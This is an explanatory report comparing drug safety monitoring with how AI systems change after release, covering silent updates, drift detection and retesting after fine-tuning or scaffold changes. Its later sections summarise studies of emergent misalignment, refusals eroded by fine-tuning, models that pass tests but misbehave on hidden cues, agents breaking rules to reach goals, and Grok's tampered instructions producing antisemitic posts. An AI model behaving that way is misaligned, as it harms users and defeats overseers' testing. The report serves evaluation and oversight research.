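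The VIGOR investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. No group had taken a placebo, so the trial could not rule this out. But to account for the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five, far more than aspirin does. There were only about 20 heart attacks in one group and 4 in the other, however, so chance could have exaggerated the difference.

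Outside researchers had little data at first because the trials that supported rofecoxib's approval did not appear in peer-reviewed journals until November 2000. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems, but it asked Merck only to add precautions to the label and did not require another safety trial, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The warning appeared 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. The FDA could not order a label change at the time. Merck could have used a faster route to add the warning, but it would have had to accept that the evidence linked its drug to the heart problems.

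The APPROVe trial settled the question, although it was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented new growths in the bowel. Researchers gave rofecoxib or a placebo to 2,586 people who had already had such growths. According to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, there were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib that month.

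By then more than 80 million people had used the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply that number by the trial's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients and get about 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. The true number is probably lower, because many people took rofecoxib only when they were in pain, for much less time than the trial patients did.

### What health records could have added

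Records of prescriptions and diagnoses fill the main gaps in voluntary reports. They include heart attacks that nobody suspected the drug of causing, and they cover patients who took the drug and stayed well. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to test how early such data could have revealed rofecoxib's risk.

One comparison matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months earlier. Another compared the last three months before each patient's illness with earlier three-month periods for the same patient. Patients had taken rofecoxib in 42% of the final periods and 29% of the earlier ones, which implied an 83% higher risk. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between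 people, such as sex or genes.

The authors then repeated both analyses as if they had been working at the time. Comparing patients with themselves gave a clear result with two years of data, by May 2001, and the matched comparison gave one with three years. They conclude that health records could have exposed the risk well before traditional methods did. The FDA had already received the VIGOR results in June 2000, so the first warning would still have come from that trial. The records would have added evidence that did not depend on naproxen, about 11 months before the label changed.

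The two-year estimate was also suspiciously high, at almost four times the normal risk, compared with 1.8 times over the whole period. Rofecoxib was still new then, and the researchers acknowledge that growing use of a drug inflates this kind of estimate. They also knew which drug and which harm to examine. Patadia and colleagues screened seven European databases using a method that requires no prior suspicion, and they detected the heart attack risk four years earlier than it was detected through voluntary reports. But they too were looking back at a known case. A regulator monitoring thousands of drugs and illnesses would have had to distinguish this signal from many false alarms.

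### Why a late warning can still help

A new warning protects patients only if doctors act on it, by choosing another drug, lowering the dose or testing patients first. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention that rofecoxib prescribing fell after the 2002 label change. The warning could guide doctors because people starting rofecoxib in 2002 received the same active substance as patients in the VIGOR trial, though often at a lower dose.

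The same stability let researchers combine evidence from several years. With a single year of British records, the matched comparison put the risk for current users between 0.06 and 4.33 times that of past users, so the drug could have been strongly protective or seriously dangerous. The estimate became clear only when the researchers added the second and third years. Evidence about one drug applies less reliably to another, even a closely related one. Two other drugs in the same class, parecoxib and valdecoxib, also raised the risk of heart problems in trials, but the evidence for celecoxib was conflicting.

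A late warning helps more the longer the drug stays on sale afterward. A drug that gets its first major warning after 4.2 years and stays on the market for 20 years carries that warning for almost 16 of them. Rofecoxib carried its heart warning for only 29 of its 64 months on the market.

Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. People with a gene variant called HLA-B\*1502 run a much higher risk, but researchers identified the link only decades after the drug was approved, according to *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs*. The variant is found mainly in people of Asian ancestry, and since 2007 the US label has included advice to test patients from those populations before prescribing the drug.

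## What changes in an AI system after release, and how often

Doctors who prescribe carbamazepine today can draw on decades of reports about the same molecule. Evidence about an AI system would remain applicable in the same way only if no part of the system changed.

Many people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, where the developer largely decides which model answers. Businesses usually connect their own software through an application programming interface (API) and request a model by name. Some names, often containing a date, refer to a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a model that is meant to stay the same. Others are aliases, which the developer can switch to a newer snapshot at any time.

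### The parts that can change

| Part | Who can change it | How fast users get the change | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; some business customers, by fine-tuning; anyone with a downloaded copy | At the next request if an alias moves; over days in a phased launch | Usual for new models, less common for updates to existing ones |
| System prompt | The developer in its own apps; business customers in theirs; users can often choose a tone | At the next conversation or software update | Occasional |
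| Scaffold and tools | The developer or business customer; users can switch some tools on or off | Sometimes within a running task | Usual for new features |
| Safeguards | The developer, or a company that hosts the model | At the next request | Rare |
| Serving settings | The developer or host; users can sometimes choose how long the model reasons | At the next request | Occasional |

New model weights can reach users in stages. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Business customers have also been able to fine-tune some OpenAI models for their own use, but OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

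A system prompt is quicker to change because changing it requires no training. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI used a new prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Tools can change even during a task. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, businesses that build agents on its service have been able to replace an agent's tools mid-session since 30 October 2026. Some replacements take effect the next time the software calls the model, so an agent can start a task in one version and finish it in another.

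Safeguards can differ between companies that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure cloud filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not. A business that switches between them can therefore get different behaviour from the same GPT-5 model.

Serving settings include numerical precision. Hosts can round a model's weights to fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

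Another setting is reasoning effort, which limits how long a model works on a problem before answering. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also shortened the "Extended" setting, which people choose for hard problems, by mistake, and corrected the error 25 days later. Developers can also change which model answers. In March 2026 OpenAI began switching paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini once they had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance.

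Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on what they disclose about changes to their AI systems after release. Eight kept public release notes, which mostly covered new models and prices. Fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. One person scored the developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show how many changes went unmentioned.

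### Release intervals and version lifetimes

OpenAI publishes the dates of its API releases. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* instead gives the earliest date the company might retire each current model. For Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, that date is 16 April 2027. The table assumes the other Opus dates also fall one year after release. It leaves out smaller and specialised models.

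| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model in the series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
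| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

Both series gained a new model about every two months. By the same method, Anthropic released 12 models across its whole range between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or one every 25 days, counting models released on the same day as one.

Google published safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Its Vertex AI cloud offers an alias that points to the latest stable Gemini model, so customers who use it switch to new models automatically.

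A new release does not necessarily end the life of the old model. In the API, customers can usually keep using a snapshot for more than a year:

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Actual or planned end of API access | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
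| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

Even the GPT-4o snapshot will have lasted only about a quarter as long as the drug Eprex did before its manufacturer changed its stabiliser. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, although it gave three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

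Models last for less time in ChatGPT than in OpenAI's API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, but API customers can use it until April 2027. OpenAI also gives API customers an alias that points to the current chat model in ChatGPT, and its changelog lists the date of each replacement. Between 11 December 2025 and 24 November 2026, OpenAI replaced that model nine times. The replaced models had lasted between 13 and 62 days, with a median of 43.

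These figures overstate the version lifetime in the strict sense, because other parts of the system changed during those periods. The GPT-5.2 chat model lasted 61 days, for example, but the new system prompt of 22 January split that period into at least two versions.

Some versions last only days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after introducing it, because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images. It kept the same names but advised customers who used images to rerun their tests.

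### Studies of unannounced change

Release notes cover only the changes a company decides to announce. Researchers can look for others by repeatedly sending the same question to a service. But a language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so researchers have to separate real changes from ordinary variation.

An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Much of that fall came from easily removed formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The researchers also repeated questions to the same version and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). OpenAI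 had labelled the March and June versions as different, so the study measured how much an update can change behaviour, not how often companies make updates without notice.

Later researchers have monitored services continuously. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities that a model calculates before it chooses each token, a word or part of a word. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The method has four steps:

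1. Every hour, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities.
2. For each token on the list, calculate the average over 24 readings and over the next 24.
3. Average the differences between the two periods, ignoring their signs: S = (1/n) × Σ |a − b|, where a and b are a token's averages in the two periods and n is the number of tokens.
4. Report a change if S exceeds 1 and is also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

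With natural logarithms, a shift of 1 means that a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The second condition prevents false alarms from services whose readings always fluctuate. Hourly monitoring of one service cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

The team followed 189 endpoints, some for four months or more, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year on those of Fireworks, a hosting company. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The published weights had not changed, so the changes apparently came from how the hosts ran the models.

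The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new software or a different chip, and its conditions are so strict that it would miss small changes. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not discuss details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not answer.

A second method needs only the model's answers. At the lowest "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, the model should always choose the most likely token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost equally likely, and tiny differences in the calculation determine which one the model chooses. A slight change to the weights can make one token clearly more likely, so that only one of the two answers appears.

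Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for such prompts on commercial services. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, sending each endpoint up to five of these prompts, three times each. If two answers are equally likely, one prompt gives three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts do so in only about one in 1,000 checks. The researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

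They found eight changes, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is almost three times the earlier rate, but this sample consisted of cheap services, and 23 days is a short period for estimating a yearly rate. One change matched an announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who had not read the company's changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name.

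Hosts may also serve something other than the published weights from the start. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested services offering Llama, Meta's downloadable model, and found that a third deviated from the reference weights. A mismatch does not prove that a host swapped the model, though. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a host's own system prompt can change the answers enough for a text-based test to wrongly flag an honest company.

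The model behind an alias can change repeatedly. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 under one alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

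The newest models are becoming harder for outsiders to monitor. GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or let customers set the temperature, and Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from its latest API, so researchers would need other methods for these models. They may also face legal obstacles, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted performance testing or were broad enough to discourage it.

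### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Altered instructions for Grok went live three times in 2025. xAI blamed employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third, as Chauvin and colleagues summarise.

In February an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after an unauthorised edit, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI then published Grok's system prompts and promised to stop employees from changing them without review. In July an update led Grok to post antisemitic messages. xAI said the update had been live for 16 hours and that the underlying language model did not cause the posts.

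None of these incidents required new training. One person's edit changed what every user of Grok on X received, and testing the weights alone would not have revealed the problem. Because Grok posted its replies in public, users could compare them and quickly point out the problem. A similar fault in private conversations would be harder to notice.

### Anthropic's reviews of faults in Claude

Anthropic has twice published detailed reviews after users complained that Claude had become worse. In the first, in September 2025, it attributed the problems to three overlapping infrastructure faults. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, but a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). A second fault corrupted some answers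 from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, and a third affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and the faults' symptoms differed between them, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Two people could request the same model at the same moment and get answers of different quality. The company denied reducing quality to save capacity. In its notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), it said users' detailed reports had helped it find the faults.

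The second review, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerned Claude Code, a programming tool, and two related products. It traced the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026:

| Change | Start | End | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Forgetful and repetitive work |
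| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | A 3% fall on one test |

Anthropic had announced the first change in a message inside the product. It had made the second to cut computing costs when people returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once but cleared it at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch the fault.

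The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. Engineers found the drop in performance only when they ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

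Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic announced its findings. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected throughout, even while Opus 4.6 worked badly in another product for weeks.

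### What stays exactly the same

A set of weights can be more uniform than any drug, because every intact copy of a downloaded file contains the same numbers. Even the new Levothyrox tablets can differ slightly in dose. Weights also do not degrade in storage. Anyone can check a copy by computing its hash, a short code that changes if any digit in the file changes. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash and keeps old ones available, so a tester can confirm that a customer is getting the same files months later.

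Dated snapshots on a developer's own servers also seem fairly stable. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. However, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports evidence of instability from an experiment in which the same snapshot judged another AI agent's work. The judge's preferences strongly influenced the agent in all eight runs in May 2026, but in eight runs of the same procedure in June, the measured influence was exactly zero every time.

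The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have updated the snapshot without announcing it. Sixteen runs are enough to show that something changed, but a fault in the software around the model could also produce a result of exactly zero every time, so this is weak evidence against the reliability of snapshots in general.

Developers can also keep old weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has committed to preserving the weights of its past models, and it hopes to make those models publicly available again one day. In principle, researchers could test a retired model years later if someone had also kept its system prompt, scaffold and settings.

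A business that chooses a dated snapshot and controls its own prompt and tools can therefore keep much of its AI system unchanged for a year or more. People who use a chatbot have much less control. Of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that offered both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

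## What earlier safety tests show after a change

After any part of an AI system changes, its old safety test results describe an earlier version. To find out how far those results apply to the new version, researchers test a system, change one part and test it again.

Outsiders often cannot tell which version of a system was used in a published test. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers they examined publish figures from safety tests, and six compare successive releases. But they found no public mechanism linking those figures to the version now in use.

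### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Businesses fine-tune models to make them better at ordinary tasks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this also weakens a model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, an early downloadable model from Meta, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the developers prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the most harmful grade:

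| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures for each model differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each collection. The researchers suggest that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be more helpful makes it less cautious. The damage varied by type of request, and requests about malware and fraud were consistently among the worst affected.

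Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 such examples added to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave answers graded most harmful about 20% of the time. Larger weight changes at each training step generally did more harm to safety.

These models are now old, but more recent experiments have had similar results. *SPQR* (2025) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, models often followed prompts as well as before and produced output of equal or better quality, but harmful behaviour returned. A developer who tested only how well the new version performed would have approved it.

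Harmless training can also leave a behaviour intact. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small downloadable model, on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. He then tested it with questions that offered more resources or access than its task required. It declined 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% before training. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%, but that test had only 35 requests, so the fall could be due to chance.

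### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or fed up with a husband. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave such answers about 50% of the time. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

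Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not behave like this. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not when the user in each example had asked for it, such as for a security lesson. The researchers therefore think the intention implied by the examples matters as well as their content. The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who repeated the kind of test Qi and colleagues used could easily have missed the change.

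The 20% figure overstates how often the effect occurs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure comes from eight questions the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 downloadable models, only two showed it in both training runs and three more showed it in one.

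Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of the models saved during training. In five of the seven affected runs, they could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill they were training. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful about early stopping because the model they tracked, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was still improving at the coding task after its misalignment had begun to grow. A developer would have to test for misalignment repeatedly during training to know when to stop.

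The largest comparison so far covers 104 fine-tuned models, made by training eight downloadable models on 13 sets of data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours in each, including deception, discrimination and flattery, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, could not score badly just by repeating it. For each behaviour they calculated

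shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The average shift ran from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose overall rate of bad answers barely moved, from 13.5% to 13.7%. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts also hardly changed.

Qwen3.8-27B may be less robust than it looks. The researchers used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts only some of a model's components, and it may have left most of the important ones unchanged because of this model's unusual design. Another method might give a different result.

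Domingues and colleagues also scored all 104 models on the eight questions from the original experiment. The score was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall but a poor guide to what had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on average, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

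### Changes that a standard test can miss

Kaplan's study also shows how a setting can hide the effects of training. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same medical questions but replaced some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, then tested each copy with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off:

| Share of harmful answers in training | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
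|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

The results were similar when the copies were offered extra resources. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers declined the offers 30 percentage points less often than the copy trained only on correct ones. With reasoning on, the two declined about equally often, and even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the difference.

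A developer could therefore test a model with reasoning on, find nothing wrong and release it, then expose a safety problem months later by reducing the reasoning to save money. OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026 without retraining the model. Nobody has shown that this made it less safe, and Kaplan studied a much smaller model that he had damaged on purpose. But his results mean that safety test results from one reasoning setting may not hold for another.

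Attempts to repair a model can also make it look safer than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training data with good data, adding a round of training on helpful and harmless answers, and giving the training examples instructions that account for the bad behaviour. With all three, models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues, which testers may not know to try.

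### New models and new scaffolds

A successor model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks rules to reach its goal. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, so a good result for one generation did not guarantee a good result for the next. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

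Changes can also affect only some tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a small manual check of several Claude models in which code for database queries and logins stayed stable from one model to another, while tasks that required a strict data format often broke.

A new scaffold can change what a model can do without changing its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. They estimated that most of these improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may therefore not hold once somebody gives the model better tools.

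The same model can score differently when its scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools, changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. On a related test, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

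Other scaffold changes had little effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three downloadable models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, although one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large effect on how long it took.

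*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing an agent's scaffold can change which tasks it solves without changing its overall score. The paper also measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower estimate is very uncertain.

Small tests exaggerate such differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a new scaffold changed GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. Random variation in a single run was about two tasks.

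Capability scores say little about safety, so Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested safety directly. He ran six leading models on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and when to refuse, first without a scaffold and then in three kinds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers:

| Scaffold | How it works | Change in share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools | −0.8 points |
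| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | −7.3 points |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, and the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds met that standard. Much of the fall with map-reduce may come from how it altered the questions. Most were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options.

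The averages hide large differences between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. His scaffolds were simple and built for the experiment, and he used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, so he asks for an independent replication.

Changing the scaffold can also make a system safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 that never refused harmful tasks in their original scaffold. When the researchers added a step for considering safety and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed nearly all the harmless ones.

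### Why AI has no bioequivalence test

For a reformulated tablet, two blood measurements can replace new clinical trials because most drugs reach the organs through the blood. Researchers know of no small set of measurements that could do the same for a language model. The refusal rate is not enough, since the models in the insecure-code experiment typically kept refusing harmful requests while their other answers got worse. An average over many behaviours is not enough either, since Kaplan found in a preliminary run that the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change even though some of them clearly had.

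Gringras's test came closest in form to a bioequivalence study, because he set a margin in advance and asked each configuration the same questions. But his result covers only the kinds of question he asked. Although there is a biological reason to expect a drug that passes to match in its other effects too, there is no similar reason to expect a model that is equally truthful in two scaffolds to be equally careful with a customer's bank account in both. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.88. He advises against basing release decisions on such a score.

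Measurements from inside the model may be a better candidate. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, and researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to traits such as deceptiveness. In Kaplan's experiment, these patterns shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data rose, even when the model's answers with reasoning turned on looked unchanged. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

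If such readings predicted behaviour across many models and kinds of change, they could do for AI some of what blood levels do for drugs. So far the evidence comes from a few models and one family of problems. Outside testers also cannot take these readings from models such as GPT-6 or Claude, because they have no access to the models' internals. For now, developers have to retest a behaviour to find out whether it has survived a change.

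### How many prompts a comparison needs

Testing again is useful only if the test is large enough. Suppose a developer gives two versions 1,000 test prompts each. The old version fails on 2% of them and the new one on 3%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would calculate

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, p is their average and n is the number of prompts per version. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the versions are equally good and chance alone produces a gap in either direction.

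| Prompts per version | Failures, old and new | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 30 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 200 and 300 | 4.5 |

With 1,000 prompts, the developer cannot reliably tell the versions apart, even though the new one seems to fail 50% more often. If the true failure rates are 2% and 3%, a test of this size will detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 prompts per version. If a rare failure doubles from one in 10,000 answers to two in 10,000, detecting the change 80% of the time takes about 235,000 prompts per version.

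Many safety tests are much smaller. Gringras calculated that with 500 questions per configuration and 90% of answers initially safe, he could expect to detect a fall of about 5.8 points in a single comparison, so he pooled results from several sets of questions. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes about four times as many questions.

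A developer can learn more from the same prompts by comparing the two versions' results on each one. For example, the old version might fail on 20 prompts and the new one on 30. If the new version fails on the same 20 and ten others, all ten changes are for the worse. Ten changes would all go in the same direction by chance only about once in 500 comparisons if improvements and declines were equally likely. If the versions fail on entirely different prompts, 20 results have improved and 30 have got worse, which is much weaker evidence of a decline.

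*RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A different outcome isn't necessarily bad, but the developer can use it to find cases to inspect. The measure misses cases where a right answer becomes a wrong one, because both versions still answer. It also picks up random variation, so a tester first needs to ask the same version the same questions twice. Kaplan did this with every model he tested, and two sets of answers to the questions about extra resources typically differed by about 3 points.

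### How small losses add up

A product can deteriorate even when each version is properly compared with the last. Requiring proof that every update is better would block many useful changes, so a regulator might allow a new version to be slightly worse, within a set margin. If the margin is one percentage point and each version is a full point worse than the last, twelve updates can lower performance by twelve points even though every one passes the test. At the rate OpenAI replaced the current chat model in its API during 2026, twelve updates would take about 15 months.

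Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials in which a new treatment has to show only that it is not much worse than the current one. If each treatment that passes becomes the standard for the next, effectiveness can decline step by step. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) warned in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the danger is greater for medical software because companies can change it quickly and easily.

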